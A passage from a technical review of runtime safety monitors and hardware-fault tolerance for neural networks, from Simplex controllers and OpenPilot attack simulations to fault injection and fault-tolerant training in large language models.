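Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, tested the idea on an inverted pendulum, a rod that a motor keeps balanced upright. Their monitor calculates an instability index from the pendulum's angles and speeds. When the index reaches 1, the simple controller takes over, and the network regains control once the index falls below 0.1. The gap between these thresholds prevents rapid switching. The simple controller also takes over if the network misses its deadline. After a strong push, the pendulum began to lose its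 balance under the network's control, and the simple controller restored it.

This version lacks the full guarantee because the monitor checks the current state rather than the predicted next one. A single bad command could move the pendulum beyond recovery before the monitor reacts. Nesti and colleagues accepted this risk because such a failure never happened in their experiments and the calculation had to be fast.

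Nesti and colleagues also built a monitor for a small rover, which measures distances with a laser scanner. The monitor limits the rover's speed to 1.5 m/s near an obstacle, then to 1 m/s as the rover gets closer, and stops it when it is very close. When they doubled the network's output to imitate an attack, the rover still completed its 20-metre course. When they threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor issued a stop command within 100 milliseconds.

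*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) removes the need to verify even the fallback controller. Before the network's command takes effect, the fallback must supply a series of further commands that would bring the machine into a permanently safe state. The monitor checks the series against a model and stores it if it is safe. If a later check fails, the machine carries out the rest of the last stored series. So the guarantee depends on the model and the monitor, but not on either controller.

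### Setting an alarm threshold

Some errors don't look dangerous, such as a distance reading of 30 metres when the true distance is 25. To find them, a designer can compare the output with an independent estimate, but has to decide how large a difference should raise an alarm.

Bounds on how a network responds to noise can supply this threshold. Suppose a network with a Lipschitz constant of 0.8 predicts a car's next speed from its current measured speed, and the noise is at most 0.5 m/s in 95% of measurements. Noise within that limit can shift the prediction by up to 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 m/s and the next measurement by up to 0.5 m/s, which gives a threshold of 0.9 m/s. If the network is otherwise accurate, a false alarm can occur only when the noise in at least one of the two measurements exceeds 0.5 m/s, so its probability is at most 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%.

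The same threshold determines which faults the system can miss. A fault that suddenly shifts the next measurement by 1 m/s may go undetected if the noise shifts it in the opposite direction. As long as the noise stays within its range, only a shift of more than 1.8 m/s is certain to raise an alarm.

Hashemi, Fazlyab and Ruths (2021), in *Performance Bounds for Neural Network Estimators*, extend this to networks that use the current measurement and N earlier ones. If each noise value stays within its range with probability p, the false-alarm rate is at most

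$$1 - p^{\,N+2}$$

In a simulation of an object sliding along a rotating beam, this bound was 14.3%, but the actual rate was 0.7%. The threshold was so wide that two simulated faults raised an alarm in only 25% and 27% of measurements. One fault shifted the readings by 0.3 in each direction, which is less than the noise range of about 0.36. In a simulated water tank with a partly blocked drain, the alarm rate was 58%, and there were no false alarms in normal operation.

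Lowering the threshold would catch more faults but cause more false alarms. At 50 measurements a second, even a 0.7% false-alarm rate means a false alarm about every three seconds. Waiting for repeated alarms helps if the fault persists. For example, the system could check measurements in groups of ten and react only when a group has two or more alarms. If alarms are independent, it would then react falsely about every 95 seconds and catch the shifted sensor within one group 76% of the time.

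Aviation engineers convert this trade-off into a bound on the undetected error. Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, consider a landing system in which a network locates points such as the corners of the runway in a camera image. A conventional program then calculates the aircraft's position from these points. If no position fits all the points well, the system rejects them, a check that *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) had already adapted from satellite navigation. Bruvik and colleagues calculate how large a position error could still get through:

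$$\text{protection level} = g\,\bar\lambda + k\sigma$$

Here g is the position error that the worst fault causes per unit of misfit, and λ̄ is the largest misfit a fault can cause and still have more than a permitted probability of being missed by the check. The term kσ allows for ordinary noise. The aircraft may use the position only if the protection level is below the alert limit, aviation's term for the tolerance ε.

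With four points, limiting false alarms to one in 100,000 requires a misfit threshold of 4.8 standard deviations of the noise. Allowing one in 1,000 would lower the threshold to 3.7 and reduce λ̄, which would tighten the protection level but make the system reject good measurements more often. Adding points tightens the protection level much more. In simulations one kilometre from the runway, the protection level for the distance along the approach fell from over 400 metres with four points to below 26 metres with 30.

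These figures apply only when a single point is faulty. If many points shift consistently, they fit a wrong position perfectly and the check does not detect the error. Bruvik and colleagues assume that points fail independently, but the same network locates all of them, so a hardware fault in a shared layer could shift them together.

### A checker that fails with the network

The monitor also runs on hardware, so it can also fail. Nesti and colleagues ran the monitor and the network on the same chip, in two virtual machines (separate software environments that cannot write to each other's private memory). This protects the monitor from an attacker who takes over the network's software, but not from a complete failure of the chip. A second computer would help, but it would add size and weight and use more power. In real cars, OpenPilot's limits on commands run on a separate device connected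 to the car's data network. Since a range check takes only a few operations, designers can also run three copies of it, which is rarely practical for a large network.

A checker on separate hardware helps little if it relies on the same corrupted data. Chen, Xiao and colleagues simulated an attack that made OpenPilot overestimate the distance to the car ahead. Without safeguards, all 120 runs ended in an accident. Automatic emergency braking prevented 19% of the accidents when it used the corrupted distance, and all of them when it had its own sensor.

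### Wrong labels

Clipping can't correct a wrong class label, because labels have no numeric range. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani et al., 2026) addresses this problem for collision-avoidance networks similar to those from ACAS Xu. The correct advice comes from a table too large for current aircraft computers, so a network stores a compressed version. Before deployment, the designer checks the network against every entry in the table and saves the entries it gets wrong in a small override table. Networks that were right for at least 97% of entries gave the best results. For horizontal manoeuvres, the combined system was almost a thousand times smaller than the original table and agreed with it at every entry.

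The override table doesn't protect against hardware faults, because it lists only the intact network's mistakes, and a flipped bit can cause new ones. The method also requires a complete table of correct answers, which doesn't exist for camera images.

If a label leads to a physical action, the designer can check the action instead. In simulations with several F-16s, *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture* converts advice such as "strong left" into a series of commands and checks whether the aircraft stay far enough apart. This check doesn't depend on knowing whether the advice was right. When a label goes to a person, as with a medical diagnosis, there is no movement to simulate, so the system can only compare the label with another estimate or decline to answer.

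### When the fallback does more harm

An emergency stop on a motorway may be more dangerous than a steering error of 2 degrees. In simulations by Chen, Xiao and colleagues, safeguards made things worse in several cases. When both the distance and the steering were wrong, a simulated driver alone prevented 69% of accidents, but adding the range check and automatic braking reduced this to between 50% and 52%. The researchers attribute the drop to the braking system overriding the driver. That can't be the whole explanation, because the driver and the range check without automatic braking prevented only 38%.

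They also tested a second neural network as a fallback for distance errors. It reduced forward collisions from 82.5% of runs to 1.7%, but the share of runs in which the car left its lane or hit a vehicle beside it rose from 17.5% to 65.8%.

A designer can reduce this risk by verifying the fallback and by not intervening when the error is within ε. Gradual intervention also helps. In Singletary and colleagues' F-16 altitude test, it always left the pilot partial control, but the aircraft bobbed up and down near the limits while the pilot kept pushing against them. Giving the filter more authority could have damped this motion, but it would have left the pilot with less control.

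### Errors that stay inside the limits

An attacker who knows the limits can stay just within them. *Dirty Road Can Attack* explains that OpenPilot's rate limit allows a change of only 1.25 degrees per camera image, so an attack has to mislead the network over many consecutive images. But in simulations by Chen, Xiao and colleagues, a 3% change in the network's curvature command made the car leave its lane in every unprotected run. A driver, a range check and independent emergency braking together prevented only 53% of these accidents.

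One defence is to limit the accumulated error. Let Δ<sub>k</sub> be the difference between the command and an independent estimate at step k, and c the difference expected in normal operation. The monitor keeps a running sum,

$$S_{k+1} = \max(0,\; S_k + \Delta_k - c)$$

and raises an alarm when it exceeds a threshold τ. Chen, Xiao and colleagues used this rule to activate their fallback network. In the steering example, with c = 1 degree and τ = 10 degrees, a fault of one step raises the sum to 4, after which it returns to zero without an alarm. During the longer fault the sum is 4 after the first step and 13 after the second, so the alarm comes when the steering wheel is at 10 degrees instead of 100.

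If there is no alarm, the differences over n steps add up to at most τ + n × c, so their total can still grow without limit as n increases. An attacker who holds the steering wheel 1 degree off never raises the detector's running sum above zero, but the car drifts about 1.9 metres sideways in ten seconds.

To prevent this, the monitor has to measure the car's position with a separate sensor and hand over to a safe controller before the deviation becomes too large. It also has to include the car's heading and steering angle when it calculates whether the safe controller can still recover. When the twenty-step fault ended, the car was only 12 cm off its path, but even the fastest permitted countersteering could not keep the deviation from reaching 1.2 metres.

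## What can be bounded in a large language model?

A designer can check a steering command against a range because the command is a number. A large language model produces text, and the difference between two sentences has no measure comparable to degrees of steering error. Errors in the numbers inside the model can be measured, but even a small one can reverse the meaning of an answer.

An LLM generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The program running the model either takes the token with the highest score (greedy decoding) or draws one at random according to the probabilities (sampling). It then appends the token to the text and runs the model again on the longer text.

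### Two nearly tied tokens

Suppose a user asks whether two medicines are safe to take together. The score is 4.02 for "No" and 4.00 for "Yes", and all other tokens have negligible probability, so "No" has a probability of 50.5%. A disturbance then shifts each score by 0.015, to 4.005 for "No" and 4.015 for "Yes". The probability of "No" falls only to 49.75%, but greedy decoding now selects "Yes".

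Every later token depends on the text so far, so the model will probably go on to generate an explanation of why the combination is safe. After the first token, an engineer learns little by comparing the model's scores with those of the undisturbed run, because the two runs are continuing different texts.

### What a guarantee could cover

For greedy decoding, a bound on the scores can still guarantee that the whole text stays the same. Suppose a disturbance can't move any score by more than ε as long as the preceding text is the same. If the margin between the top two scores exceeds 2ε at the first token, that token doesn't change. The second step then starts from the same text, so the same reasoning applies, and the whole answer is unchanged if the margin exceeds 2ε at every step of the undisturbed run. Long answers rarely meet this condition. If 1% of tokens have a smaller margin, scattered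 at random, a 500-token answer has only a 0.7% chance of containing none of them.

Sampling is more forgiving, because a small change in the scores causes only a small change in the probabilities. If no score moves by more than ε, the odds of any group of tokens change by a factor of at most e<sup>2ε</sup>, and its probability changes by at most ε/2. In the medicine example this limit is 0.75 percentage points, which is almost exactly the change that occurred. For a text of T tokens, the probability that it has any given property, such as containing dangerous advice, changes by at most

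$$\frac{T\,\varepsilon}{2}$$

With ε = 0.0001 and 500 tokens, that is 2.5 percentage points.

Both guarantees need an ε that holds for every text the model might continue. The layer-by-layer methods don't supply one for an ordinary transformer, because standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant. So researchers measure averages over random faults instead.

One such average is task accuracy, the share of benchmark questions a model answers correctly. Accuracy can stay the same even when faults change individual answers, because a fault can also turn a wrong answer into a right one. It is also a poor measure of how faults affect a weak model. *Not All Errors Are Equal* found that faults had hardly any measurable effect on tests in languages such as Estonian and Haitian Creole, where the models were already close to guessing.

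The rate of silent corruption is closer to what users care about. Sun and colleagues count an output as corrupted only if it differs from the fault-free text and is also wrong. If the correct answer is "There are 5 people", then "There are 4 people" counts as corrupted, but "The number of people is 5" doesn't. Measuring this rate requires reference answers, which many requests to an LLM don't have. Neither average applies to attacks, because an attacker can ruin a model with a few well-chosen bit flips.

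### Which errors matter during generation

An LLM first processes the whole prompt, a stage called prefill. It stores intermediate results for each token in the key-value (KV) cache so that later steps don't have to recompute them. *Not All Errors Are Equal* treats calculating the first output token as a separate stage.

Each test run had one flipped bit, either in an activation or in a stored weight. A wrong activation affects a single pass through the model, whereas a wrong weight stays wrong for the rest of the run. The experiments tested three models with about 4 to 9 billion parameters on 13 benchmarks, with greedy decoding and the 16-bit format FP16. The table shows the models' average accuracy by the stage in which the fault occurred. BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions, GSM8K of mathematical word problems and HumanEval of programming tasks.

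| Benchmark and fault | No fault | Prefill | First token | Later token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, activation | 83.7% | 82.8% | 79.5% | 83.7% |
| BoolQ, weight | 83.7% | 82.1% | 83.1% | 83.7% |
| GSM8K, activation | 61.2% | 60.4% | 60.0% | 60.5% |
| GSM8K, weight | 61.2% | 59.3% | 59.0% | 60.2% |
| HumanEval, activation | 42.4% | 40.2% | 38.5% | 42.0% |
| HumanEval, weight | 42.4% | 38.2% | 37.4% | 41.9% |

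In a yes-or-no test, the first token is the answer. An activation error while the model generates that token directly affects the scores that determine the answer, and a later fault does not change it. The first token's vulnerability is therefore partly a result of how these benchmarks work. But the first token is also vulnerable in the programming tasks, where it influences every token after it.

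The figures for later tokens probably understate the risk, because the experiments allowed up to 512 tokens for a program and many faults may have struck after a short answer was complete. A further test on one GSM8K problem covered every fourth step from 4 to 64, with 100 faults at each. Faults at most steps had almost no effect, but at two steps they reduced accuracy by up to 10%. At those two steps, the model may have been writing a number that the rest of the calculation depended on.

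The effect of a fault also depends on where in the model it occurs. On a multiple-choice science test, faults in the last three of one model's 32 blocks lowered accuracy to about 80%, compared with 81% to 82% for faults in earlier blocks. The remaining layers can partly correct errors from earlier blocks. Within the last block, the most sensitive layer was the one that compresses a long list of activations into a shorter one. Faults in that layer lowered accuracy on BoolQ by 7 to 10 percentage points.

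Faults in the top exponent bit did by far the most damage, as in other floating-point networks. However, the figures for individual bits are imprecise. For one bit position, accuracy was 93% with the fault and 84% without any fault, which must be due to chance or a misprint.

Faults in the KV cache itself were milder on average, lowering accuracy by 0.2 to 0.8 points, but their effect differed greatly between layers. In one model, accuracy was 82.5% with faults in layer 8's cache and 73.3% with faults in layer 9's.

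### Generating the first token twice

Since the first token is so sensitive, *Not All Errors Are Equal* proposes calculating it twice. The program generates the token as usual, then runs the last token of the prompt through the model again, reusing the KV cache. If the two results differ, the program discards the run and starts again.

In tests with activation faults during prefill or the first token, the comparison detected 82.20% of the faults that reduced accuracy and increased the time to the first token by 3.37%. Most of the missed faults had corrupted the KV cache during prefill, so both calculations used the same wrong context. A flipped weight could also cause the same error in both. The method suits greedy decoding, since sampling can produce different tokens without any fault. Even with greedy decoding, a near tie between tokens could cause a false alarm, because the second calculation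 processes one token instead of the whole prompt and may round differently.

Another remedy is to perform the most sensitive calculations with 8-bit integers. On the science test, this raised one model's accuracy under first-token faults from 81.76% to 83.01%, but lowered its accuracy without faults from 85.20% to 84.39%. By these figures, the change improves overall accuracy only if a fault strikes the first token in more than 39% of runs. At realistic fault rates, it would lower accuracy overall. Calculating the first token twice takes longer but does not lower accuracy.

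### Limits taken from the first token

FT2, the clipping method of Sun and colleagues, records the smallest and largest activations while the model generates the first token, widens this range somewhat, and applies it to the rest of the answer. This works because every later step processes the same prompt plus a few more tokens, so the activations stay similar. Other clipping methods record their limits in advance, which took between 4.7 and 217.5 hours per model and task on one GPU.

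To save time, FT2 clips only the outputs of critical layers. A layer is critical if no activation function or scaling operation comes between it and the next linear layer, since either could shrink a wrong value. FT2 replaces values outside the range with the limit rather than zero, because LLMs have some very large activations that are valid.

Across seven models, three datasets and more than 11 million injected faults, FT2 reduced the rate of silent corruption by 92.92% on average and increased running time by 3.42%. For Llama2-7B on GSM8K, when only exponent bits were flipped, the rate was 0.19% with FT2 and 1.25% with the best earlier clipping method. These are averages over random faults. Clipping limits each value, but using that limit to bound the scores would again require a Lipschitz constant for the later layers. Sun and colleagues say that a safety-critical application that can't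 accept any corruption may also need duplicated calculations.

FT2's weak point is that a fault during the first token can corrupt the limits. Sun and colleagues consider this risk marginal, which may be compatible with the table above despite the apparent contradiction. The table shows the damage once a fault has struck the first token, but in an answer of several hundred tokens, most faults will strike later. A designer could combine the methods by using the limits only if two calculations of the first token agree, though a fault could still widen the limits without changing the token.

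### Checks inside attention

Attention is harder to check than an ordinary matrix product because it contains a softmax. Attention first multiplies two matrices, the queries and keys, to score every pair of tokens. The softmax turns each row of scores into weights, and a second product uses them to combine the tokens' values. *FT-Transformer* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) protects all of these steps within a single GPU program, assuming that only one error occurs at a time.

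For a row of n scores s<sub>j</sub> whose largest value is m, the softmax computes

$$p_j = \frac{e^{s_j - m}}{\sum_k e^{s_k - m}}$$

An error in m matters only if it causes an overflow. Otherwise, it multiplies the numerator and the denominator by the same factor and cancels out. Dai and colleagues extend the checksum from the matrix product to the exponentials. Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, so their product must equal the exponential of the sum of the scores. For scores of 0 and −1, the exponentials are 1 and 0.368, and their product is 0.368, which equals the exponential of the sum, −1.

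The program checks only whether the denominator is within a permitted range. The largest term in the sum is exactly 1, so with 1,000 tokens the sum must lie between 1 and 1,000. If it falls outside that range, the program replaces it with an estimate. The program does not detect an error inside the range. Such an error leaves the relative weights of the tokens unchanged, which Dai and colleagues regard as sufficient. But if the true sum is 2 and a fault changes it to 900, all the weights become 450 times too small and this part of the attention layer contributes almost nothing.

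Like other checksums, these checks need thresholds because of rounding, so their success rates again have to be measured. When one bit in ten million was wrong, the new checksum covered 92.5% of errors and a conventional one covered 48%. The best threshold for the softmax check detected 97.2% of faults, with a false-alarm rate of 5.9%. Most errors left in the softmax weights were below 0.02, whereas a simpler range check left errors of up to 0.15. The protection made attention 13.9% slower on average. In simulations of four complete models, detection alone added 4.7% to the running time.

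### Models trained to tolerate faults

All these methods try to protect a model trained with perfect arithmetic. McCourt, Fiete and Chuang (2026), in *Fault-tolerant foundation models*, instead trained LLMs with the faults they would later encounter. They aim to save energy. A logic gate's energy use is proportional to the square of its voltage, so halving the voltage cuts energy use to a quarter but causes more errors.

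They simulated a chip that detects its arithmetic errors without correcting them. Matrix products consist of long sums of products, and after every four products the chip checks the running total by its remainders. Take

$$12\times5 + 9\times4 + 3\times8 + 10\times2 = 140$$

and suppose the chip also keeps the remainder of every number after division by 7. From the remainders of the inputs, it calculates that the sum should have a remainder of 0, and 140 does. If a fault changes 140 to 156, the remainder is 2 and the check fails. The chip then drops all four products and continues from the previous total.

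Dropping a block that fails the check turns an error of any size into a limited one, because it can't change the sum by more than the combined size of the block's four products. Like zeroing a damaged weight, this amounts to turning a Byzantine neuron into a crashed one. The limit is guaranteed for every error that the check detects. The check would always detect a single flipped bit in the total, since that changes the total by a power of two, which is never a multiple of 7, but it would miss an error of 14. The simulations left out such undetected errors and dropped each block with probability p, from 0 to 20%. They also assumed that everything except the matrix products in the attention and feed-forward layers runs on reliable hardware. In large models, those products make up more than 99% of the arithmetic.

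### How the cost of faults changes with size

McCourt and colleagues trained thousands of models with 8 million to 930 million parameters. They measure the effect of the faults by how large a fault-free model would have to be to predict text equally well. If a model with N = 100 million parameters only matches a fault-free model with η = 60 million, its relative capacity η/N is 60%.

Scaling laws describe how a model's loss, its prediction error on new text, falls with size and training data. For models trained with faults, McCourt and colleagues fitted

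$$L = E + e^{\,\alpha_0 - \alpha_1 n - \alpha_2 n^2} + L_D, \qquad n = \ln\frac{N}{40\text{ million}}$$

E is a floor that no model can get below, the middle term falls with size, and L<sub>D</sub> falls with the amount of data. The usual law has no α<sub>2</sub>. Because α<sub>2</sub> is positive for models trained with faults, growth reduces their loss at an increasing rate. Setting this loss equal to that of a fault-free model, with unlimited data and the same floor, gives

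$$\ln\frac{\eta}{N} = -c_0 - c_1 n + c_2 n^2$$

where the constants depend on the fault rate. The relative capacity therefore falls at first and then recovers. With the invented values c<sub>0</sub> = 0.5, c<sub>1</sub> = 0.2 and c<sub>2</sub> = 0.05, it would be 61% at 40 million parameters, 50% at 300 million and 53% at 930 million.

The recovery doesn't depend on the exact formula, since it also appears in the raw results after subtracting the effect of limited data, and the usual law poorly fits the models trained with faults. However, the subtraction means that the estimates for large models with unlimited data rely partly on smaller models, because the six largest of the 16 model sizes received at most 20 training tokens per parameter, while smaller ones received up to 320. Models also need more training text to tolerate higher fault rates.

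Models trained without faults did far worse when faults occurred. At high fault rates, more training data could make their predictions worse. McCourt and colleagues link this to individual weights and activations that are disproportionately important. Earlier research found that the number of these grows during training. Rotated Robustness spreads out such activations after training, whereas models trained with faults have to learn not to depend on them.

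They compared the token probabilities with and without faults using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. They split the divergence into two parts. The first, "heating", makes the model less decisive. For example, scores of 2 and 0 give probabilities of 88% and 12%, but if a fault halves the scores, the probabilities become 73% and 27%. Doubling the scores would undo this. The second, scrambling, changes the scores relative to each other in a way that no rescaling can repair. In models trained without faults, both parts grew quickly with the fault rate. Models trained with faults showed almost no loss from scrambling until the fault rate exceeded the rate used in training.

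### Does some capacity survive at any size?

McCourt and colleagues conjecture that below some threshold fault rate, the relative capacity stays above a positive constant however large the model is. They compare this to good error-correcting codes, whose extra bits remain a fixed fraction of the message at any length. If models instead stored more and more copies of everything, the useful fraction would shrink towards zero.

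The fitted curve isn't enough to answer the question, because it has to flatten or turn down at some point. Otherwise, with the invented constants above, the relative capacity would reach 100% at about 12 billion parameters and then exceed it, which would mean that faults improve the model.

Which of these happens depends on whether faults raise the floor E. If they raise it by, say, 0.01, a fault-free model of some finite size already reaches the higher floor. η can then never exceed that size, so the relative capacity η/N falls to zero as N grows. If the floor stays the same, η/N can level off instead. The experiments don't show which case holds, because even in the largest models the size-dependent part of the loss was still about half as large as the floor. McCourt and colleagues used the same floor of 1.55 for every fault rate.

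They estimate that a test with models of about 100 billion parameters would take around 100 million GPU-hours, compared with 40,000 for their own experiments. The idea that the models learn error-correcting codes is also an inference from the shape of the curve, as nobody has identified such a code in their weights. Even if the conjecture is true, it concerns average prediction error, so a model could keep most of its capacity and still give a dangerous answer when two tokens are nearly tied.

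### Errors that stay in the weights

An activation error during text generation disappears when the run ends, but one during training can enter the weights and remain in the finished model. In each training step, a forward pass calculates the loss and a backward pass calculates the gradient, the direction in which to adjust the weights. An optimiser then adjusts them.

Altenbernd and colleagues found that faults in the backward pass did much more harm than those in the forward pass. The usual safeguard is gradient clipping, which shortens any gradient longer than a limit τ. Neither the correct nor the corrupted gradient can be longer than τ after clipping, so this guarantees only that they differ by at most 2τ. The corrupted gradient may still point in the opposite direction. If a fault makes the gradient's length infinite, clipping multiplies the whole gradient by τ/∞ = 0. When many GPUs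 share the work, this discards the contribution of all of them for that step.

Altenbernd and colleagues catch harmful updates by watching for sudden jumps in the size of the weight changes, and they repeat any step they flag. They trained models with up to 1.3 billion parameters for 10,000 steps, with faults about once every 100 steps. In the largest model, the faults raised the loss from 3.26 to 3.34. Each fault set training back by about 30 to 40 steps on average. Repeating the flagged steps brought the loss back to 3.26 and slowed training by about 1%. In these tests, no fault could occur while a step was being repeated.

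The harm from permanent defects is harder to notice. *LLM-PRISM* reports 7,664 training runs of two small models on 16 GPUs, with one GPU producing errors modelled on simulated circuit defects. Depending on the number format, between 57% and 76% of runs ended with a perplexity within 1% of normal. But the average is again misleading. For FP16 models with an error in every step, the median perplexity was 28.58, compared with 28.54 without faults, but the worst 5% of runs ended at 192 or more. In some runs the loss looked normal throughout, but the weights moved steadily away from those of the fault-free model, and the finished model did worse on language tests.

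### Finding the errors that leave no trace

In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that faults in the queries and keys of the attention layers did the most lasting damage, even though they caused only small jumps in the loss. Faults in most other parts of the model caused large jumps that soon faded. The softmax hides much of the query and key error in the forward pass, but the altered attention keeps affecting the weight updates.

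TrainSDC calculates queries and keys twice and compares 128-bit fingerprints of the results. For the rest of the forward pass, it measures how much the activations grow across certain layers on each GPU and compares the GPUs. All GPUs have the same weights, so one that differs strongly from the others is suspect. After an alarm, the system repeats the step before changing any weights.

For the backward pass, TrainSDC uses the fact that flipping an exponent bit magnifies a number only if the bit was 0. A gradient of 2<sup>−20</sup> has the exponent bits 01101011, and flipping the fourth bit from the left multiplies it by 65,536. TrainSDC therefore multiplies all gradients by 2<sup>15</sup> first, which changes these bits to 01111010. The same flip now divides the number by 65,536, so the gradient almost vanishes instead of overwhelming the others. TrainSDC removes the factor of 2<sup>15</sup>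 before it updates the weights. The scaling doesn't help against flips of the top exponent bit, which is still 0.

Xia and colleagues tested TrainSDC on models with the architectures of Llama 3.2-1B and Qwen3-0.6B, injecting faults in almost every step. The detection rates in the table cover faults in the forward pass, and the overall rate includes a third series of tests with 1,000 wrong values per fault.

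| | Llama 3.2-1B | Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|
| Faults detected, 10 wrong values each | 43.4% | 40.9% |
| Faults detected, 100,000 wrong values each | 86.4% | 78.4% |
| Faults detected overall | 71.2% | 62.9% |
| False alarms in 814 steps without faults | 1 | 0 |
| Increase in perplexity, 10 wrong values, unprotected | 4.04 | 5.43 |
| Increase in perplexity, 10 wrong values, TrainSDC | none | none |
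| Extra running time | 1.65% | 6.76% |

TrainSDC missed more than half of the small faults, but the missed ones evidently did little lasting harm, since the models ended up as good as those trained without faults. With 100,000 wrong values per fault, unprotected training failed completely, while TrainSDC limited the increase in perplexity to about 0.17. It detected every fault in the queries and keys, but the attention scores and weights calculated from these accounted for 29% of the 797 faults it missed.

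A more thorough method is to check every training operation by running it twice, as Park, Kim and colleagues do in *SpareTrain*. They keep the overhead between 3% and 14% by using idle GPU time and calculations that training already repeats to save memory.

Calculating everything twice works best against short-lived faults, the kind Xia and colleagues assume. A permanent defect, like those at ByteDance, can cause the same error both times. Altenbernd and colleagues expect a repeated step to give a different result even on a defective GPU, because the hardware doesn't always assign the same work to the same circuits. Repeating suspicious steps on another GPU would be safer.
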